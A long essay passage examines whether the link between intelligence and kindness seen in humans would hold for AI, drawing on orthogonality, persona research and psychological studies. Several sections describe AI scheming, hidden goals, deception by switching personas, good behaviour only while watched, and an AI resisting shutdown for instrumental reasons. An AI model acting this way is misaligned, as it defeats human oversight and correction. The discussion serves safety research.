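An optimist might answer that the pattern among humans is still evidence, even if it isn't guaranteed to hold beyond humans. In an online discussion of whether orthogonality holds among humans, one participant pointed out that people with higher IQs tend to be less violent and to commit fewer crimes. He thought people who worry about AI had paid too little attention to the research on this.

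Another participant answered with an analogy to rockets. Larger rockets tend to be safer than smaller ones. The Saturn V Moon rocket was less prone to blow up than the smaller rockets of new companies, and the small rockets that armies use blow up often. It doesn't follow that a hastily built rocket a hundred times larger than the Saturn V would be safe to launch.

The first participant replied that the rocket pattern has a known explanation. Builders spend more on testing larger rockets because an explosion would cost more. Nobody tests clever brains more thoroughly than other brains, so the human pattern must have a different cause. He argued that if intelligence and goals are unrelated in machines, somebody ought to explain why they are related in people.

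He was right to ask for an explanation, but his explanation for rockets shows why the optimist needs one too. Engineers who know that testing makes large rockets safe also know not to rely on size when a large rocket hasn't been tested. Until somebody knows what connects intelligence to good values in humans, nobody can check whether AI has it. One suggestion is that clever people are less prone to blind faith and tribal thinking, and that people without these tend to agree because they share the same basic desires. If that is the cause, intelligence helps only because of what humans already want, and the machine that wants titanium cubes could be free of every prejudice and still want them.

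The analogy is not entirely fair to optimists, however, because the giant rocket in it has been thrown together, so the cause of safety is already missing. If builders tested a giant rocket as thoroughly as its cost would justify, it might be safe, and the pattern would then hold far beyond the sizes anyone had observed. A correlation can hold far outside the observed range if its cause is still present. The great distance between humans and a superintelligence is therefore a reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that the human pattern will break.

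### From a failed inference to a prediction of harm

If the narrow-sample argument succeeds, clever people's kindness is no reason to expect kindness from clever machines, but the argument is no reason to expect malevolence either. Similarly, if a witness says she saw a suspect at home on the night of a burglary, and the police then discover that she was abroad, the suspect loses his alibi, but her absence isn't evidence that he went out.

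The narrow-sample argument also counts against some pessimistic predictions. People sometimes expect a superintelligence to crave domination or revenge because powerful humans often have. That prediction also generalizes from humans to all possible minds. Cruelty involves an interest in the suffering of others, which an artificial mind need not have any more than it need have sympathy. The titanium-cube AI, for example, would be indifferent to people.

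Indifference could still be very dangerous, but showing this takes another argument. Bostrom offers one in his instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. An agent that wants cubes in the future will usually make more of them if it survives, so it has a reason to protect itself even if it places no value on its own life. Humans who tried to switch it off could then be in its way. Armstrong counts power among such aims, along with the ability to cooperate with agents of similar ability, but adds that an AI would stop cooperating once cooperation no longer served its purpose. Bostrom's argument is about what plans require, so it needs no assumptions about human psychology.

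The likelihood of harm also depends on how hard it is to give an AI good goals, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't settle. Bostrom notes that a goal may be possible for a superintelligence but hard to give it in practice, whether the goal is arbitrary or respects humans. Dung concludes that the risk of catastrophe is significant if a superintelligence is likely to exist and it is very hard to give it harmless goals, and he calls both of these strong assumptions.

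Armstrong concludes that we can't presume an AI is moral just because it is highly intelligent, and that we have to find out its goals directly. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects to similar wording, which says we "cannot rely on" a superintelligent agent being moral. People rely on many things that aren't certain, such as the sunrise and familiar economic patterns. Saying we can't rely on an AI's morality therefore suggests a risk large enough to matter in practice, and showing that an immoral superintelligence is possible doesn't establish that the risk is that large.

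The objection is sound, but how much certainty we need also depends on what we could lose. A shopkeeper can order next week's stock based on a rough sales pattern because a mistake would cost him little. A mistake about a superintelligence might be impossible to correct, so even a modest chance that the human pattern doesn't hold for AI would be a reason not to rely on that pattern.

Armstrong himself thinks the thesis matters to AI designers mainly as a warning that intelligence won't guarantee good goals. He writes that the first human-level AIs will be built by a specific team using specific methods and probably aiming for a narrow range of possible goals. We would therefore learn more about such an AI by studying those methods than by considering how many other minds are possible.

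## The case that AI systems are close to the human sample

A third position starts from Armstrong's remark that a specific team will build the first human-level AI by specific methods. People who hold it can accept that humans occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds. They deny that this tells us much about AI, because nobody will pick an AI at random from that space. Companies build language models largely from human writing, for human customers, so the models may be similar to human minds.

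### From possible to likely

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that showing unfriendly AI to be possible has "virtually no bearing" on how likely it is. One coherent example, such as the paperclip machine, is enough to show that it is possible, but showing that it has a substantial chance of happening requires evidence about the machines people are likely to build. The essay's third reading of the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and motives are almost unrelated, is stronger still. Few of the goals a superintelligence could have are compatible with human survival, so if its goal were effectively random, disaster would be almost certain.

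The economist Bryan Caplan had made a similar objection to Yudkowsky on Econlib (2016). Yudkowsky's case for worrying began with the premise that AIs are not automatically nice. Caplan answered that no species is automatically nice, including humans. He thought the conclusion required a stronger premise, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found that plausible, so he didn't dismiss the danger. Yudkowsky also had premises besides orthogonality, including instrumental convergence and the possibility that AI would gain capability very quickly.

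### No odds without a rule for drawing

A pessimist may reply that an AI's goal will probably be bad for us because nearly all possible goals are. This assumes that every possible goal is equally likely. *Counting arguments in AI safety* uses a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox to explain what is wrong with that assumption. In the puzzle, a triangle with three equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle. Someone then draws a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The puzzle is to find how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

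- Suppose you pick the chord's two endpoints at random. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first endpoint. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if the second endpoint falls on the arc opposite. The probability is 1/3.
- Suppose you pick a radius, then a random point along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The triangle's side lies half a radius from the centre, so the chord is longer if the point falls in the inner half. The probability is 1/2.
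- Suppose you pick a random point anywhere inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint. The chord is longer if the point falls inside a smaller circle with half the radius, which has (1/2)² of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Each procedure picks a chord at random, and the question has no answer until someone says which procedure to use. The odds that a random mind is kind are likewise undefined until someone says how to pick the mind. Giving every possible goal the same chance could produce very different odds from giving every possible computer program the same chance, and companies don't create AIs in either way.

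A commenter on the post objected that almost any reasonable procedure would make friendly minds rare. Of all the possible settings of the numbers inside an enormous neural network, some would produce a superintelligence, but hardly any of those would be friendly. The post's author accepted this as a more sensible starting point and answered with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet legs are common among clever animals, because evolution doesn't draw DNA at random. The author admitted that nobody knows how hard it is to set up a process that favours not killing people as reliably as evolution favours legs.

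Earlier in the discussion, the same commenter had put the chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at about 1 in 10^9999. Starting from a network trained on human text raised it to perhaps 20%, and further training to perhaps 50%. He said these were just the first numbers to come into his head, and they shouldn't be taken seriously as estimates. But they show that even for someone who believes in counting minds, the chance of friendliness depends almost entirely on the facts about training.

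In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope dispute the argument that training will probably produce schemers, meaning AIs that pretend to share our aims, because more possible goals would lead an AI to scheme than not. They apply the same reasoning to a network learning to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so 992 correct training examples still leave about 10^430,096,561 possible rules for assigning a sum to every pair. Nearly all of these rules get most other sums wrong. By this reasoning, the network should fail on new sums, but such networks do learn to add. Researchers can deliberately produce networks that fit their training examples and fail on everything else, but ordinary training doesn't produce them.

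This is a good reason not to rely on counting, but a weaker reason to expect AI to be kind. Engineers can test whether a network has learned to add by giving it new sums, but an AI that behaved well only while being watched could pass the same tests as one that cared about people.

### What developers want

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* lists nine scenarios in which intelligence and motives would go together, though its author doesn't claim to know how likely they are. In one, designing a mind from scratch proves so hard that developers copy evolved brains instead, and the copies keep the motives of the originals. In another, a system can't model social behaviour without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility, much as Railton suggests. Intelligence might also lead a system to drop goals that conflict. For example, the author wanted as a child to be both a palaeontologist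 and an astronaut, but gave up on combining them after realising how different the skills were.

In the scenario that the essay calls perhaps the most important, nearly all developers want AI with motives that humans can live with. If such motives are not much harder to produce than others, most advanced AIs will have them. A commenter, borrowing a comparison from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, argued that people could in principle give cars any goals, but that this possibility is almost no help in predicting the goals cars will have in the real world.

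Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who is very pessimistic about superintelligence, accepts part of this. He thinks intelligence and goals are roughly unrelated across all possible intelligent algorithms, but are much less likely to be unrelated across the ones programmers write, because programmers don't choose algorithms at random.

The argument from developers' intentions doesn't need the human correlation. If it works, developers are a common cause of an AI's capability and its good conduct, and the capability need not contribute to the conduct. A company would lose the benefit if it kept making its systems more capable but stopped trying to make them kind, or tried and failed. The argument gives no evidence that developers know how to succeed. Another commenter on the essay feared that AI might come ever closer to human-compatible motives without reaching them, and that the remaining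 gap could be enough for a catastrophe. The essay's answer is that even a temporary tendency towards friendly AI might be enough, if friendly systems came first and kept later ones from taking over. The early systems would have to be friendly enough to be trusted to do this.

### How a language model learns to write people

Developers' wishes would matter less if their systems started out entirely unlike humans. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect this of future AIs trained by anything like current methods, and support their view with an analogy to evolution instead of evidence. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a very different account of what those methods do, based on an idea they credit to many earlier writers.

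In pre-training, a language model learns to predict how text continues. Suppose Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, and David secretly wants the job himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. Training on a vast amount of text teaches it to write a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots. Marks and colleagues call these characters personas.

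Post-training is everything that developers do to the model after pretraining. They adjust the model so that, in dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", the Assistant's replies are more likely to be helpful and accurate. On the persona account, this selects and refines one of the characters the model can already play, rather than creating a new kind of mind. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the view, adds that human-like behaviour appears to be the default and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that didn't behave this way.

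Some of the evidence comes from AI models slipping into writing as if they were human. When a user asked Claude why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver an order in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Training a model to be useful doesn't obviously explain these statements, but a human character would naturally make them.

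Other evidence comes from models' internal activity. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for directions in this activity that correspond to character traits. In OLMo-3, these directions were present within the first 0.22% of pre-training, and researchers could still use them to steer the model's behaviour after post-training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that models encode emotions equally well before and after post-training. Both results fit the claim that the Assistant is made of material from human text. But the first study covers only four traits, and Marks and colleagues warn that current tools may be better at finding features that models keep from pre-training than features they acquire later.

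If the account is right, AI systems are much closer to the human sample than Yudkowsky's map suggests. But they are close to people as they appear in writing, which includes many brilliant villains, so any correlation between intelligence and kindness among living people may not hold among characters. A more capable model should also be better at writing every character, including cruel ones. On this account, a capable assistant is kind mainly because its developers selected a kind character, so the argument from human text still depends on their intentions and skill.

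### Cruel characters

The characters a model learns include bullies and murderers, and post-training doesn't delete them. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) points out that a persona that rarely appears under a model's default instructions can still appear when someone asks for it. Marks and colleagues describe a "toxic persona" feature that other researchers found in OpenAI's GPT-4o. It was active in versions of the model that misbehaved after narrow retraining, and when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters.

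Fictional AIs are a particular problem because the Assistant is an AI, and many of the AIs in earlier fiction, such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator, are killers. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. Post-training is very unlikely to have encouraged this. The idea apparently came from the training text, since making paperclips is a stock example in the debate about AI goals.

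The Assistant also may not be one coherent person. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the view that post-training assembles it from fragments of many speakers, and warns that an Assistant formed this way may have values nobody intended.

All of this puts AI near humans of every sort, so the nearness doesn't guarantee kindness. Marks and colleagues still find it somewhat reassuring, because if dangerous behaviour comes from ambition, paranoia or resentment, people at least know what to look for. They also propose adding stories about admirable AIs to the training text. They cite a study in which more descriptions of well-behaved AIs led to a better-behaved assistant, and more descriptions of malign ones led to a worse-behaved one.

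### Playing a part

A language model could play an Assistant with good values without having those values itself. Some people picture the model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. The monster has its own goals and plays the Assistant only while that suits it. At the other extreme, the model is like a computer's operating system, and only the Assistant running on it has goals. Marks and colleagues don't know which picture is closer to the truth.

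They also describe a possibility in between. In their example, a model can write Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics came up. In the second case, both characters are honest, but the system as a whole deceives its users, and checking each persona's character would not reveal the deception.

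Belrose and Pope doubt that an AI's good behaviour hides goals we should worry about. They think talk of goals is a way of summarising patterns of behaviour, so an AI that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet has the right goals in every sense that matters in practice. This answers the worry about hidden goals that never affect behaviour, but not the worry about motives that would lead to different behaviour in new circumstances. For example, a shopkeeper who is honest only because cheats lose customers behaves differently once cheating pays. To distinguish him from one who cares about honesty, we have to know what he would do in a situation that may not have come up yet.

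One experiment suggests that post-training changes more than what the Assistant says. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message saying that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would get a dice problem if a coin landed heads and a request for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. They stopped just before the result and let the model continue the message. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, it favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while the same model before post-training typically gave each result about even odds. The preference appeared even though the model was writing as the user, not the Assistant. The experiment can't show whether the model itself had acquired the preference or the Assistant's traits had spread to everything it wrote.

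### Learning beyond human text

Byrnes accepts that today's language models are not ruthless by default. Like the persona account, he says this is because they learned by imitating humans, who mostly aren't ruthless either. But he doesn't expect it to last. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he argues that the only two practical ways for an AI to achieve impressive things are to imitate skilled humans or to search for whatever actions will bring about a desired result, which he calls consequentialism. A powerful search exploits every loophole, so "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying", and making people happy could come to mean drugging them.

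He thinks imitation alone can't take an AI far beyond what humans already know. He asks readers to imagine that millions of language models are sealed in a box for thousands of years and develop new sciences there, as humans have since the Stone Age. Their new ideas would have to be tested against results, because errors would pile up if the models kept whatever seemed right. Over the centuries, those tests would shape the models more, and the influence of human writing would fade.

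One of the optimists who answered Byrnes in the discussion of the post thought it more than 50% likely that developers could keep a model's character decent by training for good character throughout, and pointed to inventors and entrepreneurs who pursue ambitious aims without being ruthless. Byrnes replied that such training depends on patterns in human text. A model that writes "I will be honest" tends to be honest afterward because people who write that usually are. If everyone in the training text lied straight after promising honesty, teaching a model to make the promise would teach it to lie. The further a model moves from human text, the less reason there is to expect that making the promise will lead it to be honest.

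Another participant suggested that AIs could judge one another's conduct during training, much as early humans benefited when their neighbours thought they were nice. Byrnes admitted that human kindness is a challenge to his view. Somebody who cared only about having many grandchildren could copy anything useful that a loving parent does, so one might expect evolution to have favoured ruthless people. He argues that evolution could not build such a drive into a brain, and that humans plan too poorly to exploit it. He does not expect either limit to protect us from a superintelligence.

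Nobody has yet described the disputed systems in detail, and Byrnes concedes that he has no direct evidence about them. His argument holds only if learning from results overwhelms what a model learned from people, rather than just adding to it. Marks and colleagues agree that this could happen. Programs that began with no human examples have reached superhuman skill at chess and Go through reinforcement learning, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a persona. But developers greatly expanded post-training during 2025, and Marks and colleagues have the impression that the persona account predicted behaviour no worse afterwards.

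If Byrnes is right, AI systems would resemble humans while they relied on imitation, but lose the resemblance as they became far more intelligent than us. The third position would then be weakest for the most intelligent systems, where the original inference needs it most. Those systems wouldn't necessarily be dangerous. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), takes the worry about alien motives seriously but argues that developers needn't build systems whose long-term goals we would be happy to see pursued to the extreme. An AI with strange motives might be safe because it didn't pursue long-term goals to the extreme, rather than because it was benevolent.

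### Which systems the position covers

The argument from human text fits language models whose post-training mostly refines an assistant character. A faithful copy of a human brain would be even closer to us. The argument does not apply to MuZero, which learned to play games by reinforcement learning, or to the "brain-like" learning agents that Byrnes expects to become the first superintelligences. Such agents would not start from a set of human characters, and he writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that nobody yet knows what code would give them good social motives. It is unclear whether the argument applies to language models that undergo very long reinforcement learning or that learn to run factories from sensor readings.

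The argument from developers' intentions applies more broadly, to anything people build on purpose. But if a system has learned little or nothing from human text, the case for expecting it to have good motives depends entirely on this argument.

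## How intelligence and benevolence are related among humans

Optimists and their critics mostly argue about what a link between intelligence and benevolence in humans would mean for machines, and few of them check whether the link exists. That question is about as old as intelligence testing. *Relationships between Personality and Cognitive Ability* mentions that Edward Thorndike, an early theorist of mental ability, expected virtues and social skills to go together with cognitive ability.

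Whether he was right depends on what one measures. Personality questionnaires are an attempt to measure caring through people's own reports of how much they feel for others. Criminal records measure behaviour, and tests of moral reasoning measure knowledge of what is right. The inference about AI needs a link between intelligence and caring, and caring is the hardest of the three to measure.

### Agreeableness

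Psychologists often describe personality with five broad traits, known as the Big Five. The trait closest to benevolence is agreeableness, a group of traits related to getting along with people, including compassion, politeness, cooperation and modesty.

The largest body of evidence comes from Stanek and Ones's *Personality-Intelligence Relations* (2023), which uses meta-analysis to average the results of many studies, giving larger ones more weight. Their *Personality Traits and Cognitive Abilities Relations Database* draws on research from 1925 to 2013. Across 375 samples totaling 329,621 people, agreeableness and overall cognitive ability had almost no correlation, averaging −0.01. The true correlation probably varies somewhat between settings, mostly from −0.12 to 0.09.

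Anglim and colleagues reached a similar result in *Personality and Intelligence* (2022), a separate meta-analysis with 162,636 participants. The Big Five traits most closely related to intelligence were openness to experience, with a correlation of 0.20, and neuroticism, with a correlation of −0.09. *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?*, which compares members of the high-IQ society Mensa with the general population, also reports that, of the five traits, only openness and neuroticism have reproducible links to giftedness. Agreeable people, unlike curious people, don't tend to score higher on intelligence tests.

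Hundreds of samples average out at zero, but individual studies can find something quite different. *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology* reports a correlation of −0.24 between cognitive ability and agreeableness, which would mean that more intelligent people are noticeably less agreeable. Its agreeableness factor also reflected low scores for hostility and paranoid thinking, so it isn't quite the usual trait. The result is mainly a reason not to rely on one study.

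Stanek and Ones think the average of zero may hide two relations that cancel each other out. In their book *Of Anchors & Sails*, they divide agreeableness into compassion and politeness and conclude that compassion mostly rises with cognitive ability while politeness falls slightly. They define politeness as following social rules of conduct, and compassion as being willing to spend energy on people outside one's own family. Compassion in this sense is much closer to benevolence, so if they are right about it, premise 1 is true after all.

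### One survey behind the compassion result

Across 17 samples with 357,568 people, compassion correlated with overall cognitive ability at 0.21. Random error in questionnaires and tests pulls correlations towards zero. After correcting for this, Stanek and Ones estimate the correlation at 0.26. By the benchmarks they use, 0.20 is a medium effect and 0.30 a large one.

A correlation of 0.21 is easier to picture with pairs of people. If both traits follow the usual bell curve, the chance that the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people is also the more compassionate is

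1/2 + arcsin(0.21)/π ≈ 0.57

Out of 100 pairs, the cleverer person would be the kinder one in about 57. With no correlation it would be 50.

But almost everyone in this calculation took part in a single study, Project Talent, which tested American high-school students in 1960. Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Personality-Intelligence Relations Excluding Project Talent*, repeat the analysis without it. That leaves 16 samples and 3,021 people, and the correlation drops from 0.21 to −0.01. Since the overall figure is a weighted average, one can work backwards to the correlation *r* in Project Talent alone:

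[3,021 × (−0.01) + 354,547 × r] / 357,568 = 0.21, so r ≈ 0.21

The published average is almost entirely the Project Talent result, because the other 16 samples together make up less than 1% of the participants.

The same thing happens with narrower abilities. The correlation between compassion and inductive reasoning, the ability to work out a rule from examples, falls from 0.10 to −0.04 without Project Talent. Here the remaining evidence is substantial, with 25,481 people in 39 samples. Fluid ability, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, correlated with compassion at −0.05 among 41,967 people, none of them from Project Talent.

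Project Talent's size alone is not a reason to exclude it. Its sample was representative, whereas the other 16 samples averaged fewer than 200 people each, and small samples of students often vary less in ability than the general population. But this narrower range can't explain the whole gap. If the true correlation were 0.21, samples with half the normal spread in ability should still show about 0.11. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the 90% confidence interval for the smaller samples, after correction for error, runs from −0.08 to 0.06.

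Something about Project Talent itself was probably different. Compassion correlated at 0.23 with spelling, but at only 0.03 with mechanical knowledge and 0.03 with the ability to picture objects in space. If compassion went with intelligence in general, one would expect these correlations to be more similar. Girls tend to spell better than boys and to describe themselves as more compassionate, while boys in 1960 knew more about machines, so sex differences could explain part of the pattern. Students who read well may also have been better at seeing which answers would make them look good.

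Stanek and Ones warn that Project Talent's influence makes it hard to tell whether a broader set of studies would show the same relations, but they are discussing a different trait, a liking for order. The warning applies at least as strongly to compassion, for which the other studies don't show the same relations.

Even a solid correlation would only concern how people describe themselves on a questionnaire. Someone can tick "I feel others' emotions" out of vanity, or because they mistakenly believe it. Nobody has a better measure that can be used on hundreds of thousands of people.

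### Manipulative and callous people

If more intelligent people are kinder, they should also show less of the "dark triad", three traits that involve exploiting others. Narcissism is self-importance and a sense of entitlement, Machiavellianism is cynical manipulation, and psychopathy is callousness combined with impulsive behaviour. Popular culture suggests the opposite, since fictional villains tend to be brilliant.

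O'Boyle and colleagues compared these two expectations in a 2013 meta-analysis of 48 samples and found little support for either. People high in these traits were not notably more or less intelligent than others. Stanek and Ones's more detailed results fit this, because the correlations are small and differ in direction. More intelligent people described themselves as slightly less modest, and so slightly closer to narcissism, with a corrected correlation of −0.13. But people with larger vocabularies (0.11) and better reasoning (0.13) described themselves as slightly less manipulative.

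Highly manipulative people also have a reason to lie on a questionnaire, and the cleverest of them should be best at it. If so, the studies could understate these traits more in clever people than in others.

### Crime and generosity

Optimists' best evidence is about conduct. Frisell and colleagues (2012) matched the intelligence scores of 700,514 Swedish men with the country's criminal records. The men had taken the test at about 18, when they were called up for military service, so the sample covered nearly a whole generation of men rather than a group of volunteers. Men with higher scores were clearly less likely to have been convicted of a violent crime. Accounting for family income and similar childhood circumstances changed this result little, but the relation was only about half as strong between full brothers, which suggests that something about families explains part of it.

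In *IQ and Delinquency* (1988), Moffitt and Silva tested whether convicted criminals have lower IQ scores only because more intelligent offenders avoid getting caught. They studied a group of New Zealanders whom researchers had followed since birth. They asked the teenagers in confidence what offences they had committed, and checked which of them the police knew about. If intelligent offenders were better at escaping detection, the undetected offenders should have had higher scores than the detected ones. The two groups scored about the same, and both scored below the teenagers who hadn't offended.

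So differences in detection probably don't explain the pattern, at least for the kinds of offence that teenagers commit. The same conclusion doesn't extend to fraud by an accountant, which takes skill to commit and to uncover, and requires a job that only fairly able people can get. Studies of violence therefore can't show whether clever people do less harm overall.

They also don't show whether clever people care more about others. Someone with a good salary has less reason to rob anyone and more to lose from going to prison. A person may stay out of trouble without caring what happens to others, just as a shopkeeper may give correct change only to keep his customers.

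Giving money away is closer to caring, because it costs the giver something. The Global Preference Survey asked roughly 80,000 people in 76 countries how willing they were to give to good causes and how much of an unexpected windfall they would donate. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk et al., 2018) found a modest positive relation between people's ratings of their own mathematical skills and their reported altruism.

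The sample is far more varied than most in psychology, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to one country. But the measures are weaker, because participants judged their own mathematical ability instead of taking a test, and the windfall was imaginary. People who like to think well of themselves could rate themselves as both good at mathematics and generous, which would produce a correlation even if they were neither. Richer people can also afford to be more generous with a windfall. The survey therefore gives premise 1 only a little support.

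### Professors of ethics

Moral philosophers are a useful test case for whether knowing more about morality leads people to behave better. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. They asked about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, donating blood, keeping in touch with one's mother and replying to students' emails. For some of these, they could also check what the professors had actually done.

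The ethicists held stricter views on some of the eight questions, but they did not behave unequivocally better than both other groups on any of them. Eating meat is the clearest example. About 60% of the ethicists thought it morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the professors outside philosophy.

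Professors in all three groups are highly educated and probably well above average in cognitive ability, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of intelligence itself. Ethics may also attract people who find it hard to be good, in which case studying it might have improved them without making them better than the other professors. But the result does weaken the case that understanding morality better makes people behave better. If a career spent on moral questions makes so little visible difference to how people act, we have no reason to assume that general intelligence makes a large difference by improving their understanding.

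### Highly gifted children

Thompson's case for kind AI relied on three studies of gifted children. Many claims that great intelligence leads to great goodness come from these studies.

Lewis Terman's study is the largest. In the 1920s he selected more than 1,500 children, mostly in California and mostly with IQs of at least 140. Thompson reports that the gifted nine-year-olds scored at a level more typical of 14-year-olds on tests of trustworthiness and moral stability, and that the children had low crime rates as adults. Terman's tests were better than plain questionnaires because one of them gave the children a chance to cheat.

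The trouble is that he relied heavily on teachers to name the brightest pupils in their classes, and then tested those children. A teacher may overlook a clever child who fights or disrupts lessons and put forward one who is helpful and works hard. The group would then be well behaved partly because of how teachers chose it. Many of the children also came from comfortable homes, which could help explain why so few later broke the law.

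The other two studies were much smaller. Leta Hollingworth described 12 children with IQs above 180 and found them unusually truthful and compassionate. Miraca Gross followed about 60 young Australians with IQs of 160 or more. Both researchers knew the children well enough to notice things a questionnaire would miss. But they knew which children were gifted, which could have influenced what they saw. Neither observed a matching group of ordinary children as closely, so they couldn't tell whether those children would have seemed just as compassionate.

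Gross did use one standard moral-reasoning questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test, which Thompson also cites for GPT-4. In Thompson's table, two of Gross's subjects scored 50 and 48, compared with averages of 28.7 for high-school students and 44.1 for university students. These scores are striking for children, but two children can't establish a trend. The scores also measure moral reasoning rather than kindness, as they do for GPT-4.

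These studies suggest that very intelligent children reason about morality at an earlier age than others. The studies contain no evidence that these children are crueller, but it is still unclear whether they are kinder.

### The Second World War as a test

Aaronson prefers a historical test, the Second World War. He calls it a "gargantuan, civilization-scale test of the Orthogonality Thesis" and thinks the thesis failed. In his account, the Allies had nearly all the best scientists, including von Neumann, Fermi and Turing, and all the philosophers who wrote clearly. The Nazis had some professors, mostly second-raters who resented better colleagues such as Max Planck and David Hilbert. He names Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions among major scientists. He thinks the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted more intelligent people.

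The list of exceptions is longer than that. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won the Nobel Prize in physics, campaigned for Hitler and against "Jewish physics". Oswald Teichmüller, one of the most gifted mathematicians of his generation, organised a student boycott of a Jewish professor's lectures in 1933. Aaronson also adds that Martin Heidegger was exactly the sort of philosopher he would have expected to become a Nazi. This makes his claim hard to refute, because if supporting Hitler counts against a thinker's intelligence, no intelligent thinker can have supported him.

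A bigger problem with the comparison is that many of the scientists on Aaronson's list were Jewish or had Jewish families, and the Nazis drove them out or would have killed them. Von Neumann, Szilard and Bethe could not have thrived in Nazi Germany whatever their morals. They were on the Allied side because of whom the Nazis persecuted, and would have been there even if intelligence and goodness were unrelated. The Allies also included Stalin's Soviet Union, which did much of the fighting.

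Among less exceptionally talented people, the evidence looks worse for his view. Gustave Gilbert, an American psychologist at the Nuremberg trials, gave an intelligence test to 21 of the leading defendants. Hermann Göring scored 138 and Albert Speer 128. Julius Streicher, who published an antisemitic newspaper, had the lowest score, 106, which is still a little above average. The mean was 128, which is higher than the scores of about 97% of the general population.

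Many educated Germans joined the Nazi Party. The historian Michael Kater estimated that about 45% of German physicians became members, compared with roughly a tenth of the population. Eight of the 15 officials who met at Wannsee in January 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates.

These examples don't show that intelligence makes people worse. The Nuremberg defendants had reached the top of a government, and people who do that are usually capable, whatever the government stands for. The officials at Wannsee came from a country where senior administrators often had law degrees. Most physicians were adult men, as were most party members, so a fair comparison would show a smaller gap than 45% against 10%. Some physicians also joined to protect their careers. Nobody measured how support for Hitler varied with intelligence among Germans who were free to choose, which is what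 we would need to know to test premise 1.

The records do show that intelligence was no great protection against terrible goals. Highly capable people planned and ran a genocide, and at least some of them did so with conviction. This is enough to refute the stronger version of Aaronson's claim, that great intelligence and terrible goals occur together only in rare cases that need special explanation. It doesn't refute his weaker version, that intelligent people have a slight tendency towards better goals, but the war doesn't support that version either.

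### Why the link seems obvious

Many people feel sure about this from their own experience alone. In the online discussion that produced the rocket analogy, a parent whose son had moved from a nasty class to a programme for gifted children and then to a mixed school said that the clever children were usually far nicer. Another participant said that he normally heard clever people stereotyped as edgy and mean. Both may have described their surroundings accurately.

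Experiments give a reason to distrust such impressions. In one by Myers and Everett, participants read that experts had rated either a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI as extremely high or very low in intelligence. They learned nothing about how Tom or OmegaAI treated anyone, yet they rated the intelligent version as more moral. The effect corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.33. This isn't strictly comparable with the correlations from personality research, because participants saw only the two extremes, but people evidently expect a much closer link than most of those studies find.

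People also infer intelligence from morality. Participants who read about very moral agents rated them as more intelligent, and they considered the immoral man especially unintelligent. In a follow-up, an imaginary pill made Tom either much cleverer or much more moral. Becoming more moral raised his intelligence rating by about 0.55 points on a seven-point scale, while becoming cleverer raised his morality rating by about 0.22.

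Psychologists call this a halo effect: one good quality makes a person seem to have others. It could produce the parent's impression even if cleverness and kindness were unrelated in the school, because pleasant children would seem brighter than they were and bright children would seem more pleasant. People show the effect even when they think they shouldn't. Myers and Everett describe an earlier study by Stellar and Willer (2018) in which participants judged people who had behaved immorally to be less competent, even though the participants said that moral character should have no bearing on how well someone does a job.

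Terman's teachers could have made the same error, as could anyone who rates the character of a child they know is a genius. Questionnaires avoid some of this error because the people answering usually don't know their own test scores. That may be one reason the correlation nearly disappears in questionnaire studies.

People's views about clever men are inconsistent. In the experiment where Myers and Everett's participants credited a vastly more intelligent Tom with better motives, they trusted him no more than before and thought he had become more dangerous. Trust in the machine, however, rose sharply when it became more intelligent. Participants seem to consider that a brilliant man may be dishonest, but to overlook that possibility with a computer.

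### How much of premise 1 is true

| Measure | People studied | Relation with cognitive ability | What it captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness (Stanek and Ones) | 329,621 | r = −0.01 | Caring and manners, self-described |
| Compassion, all samples (Stanek and Ones) | 357,568 | r = 0.21 | Caring, self-described |
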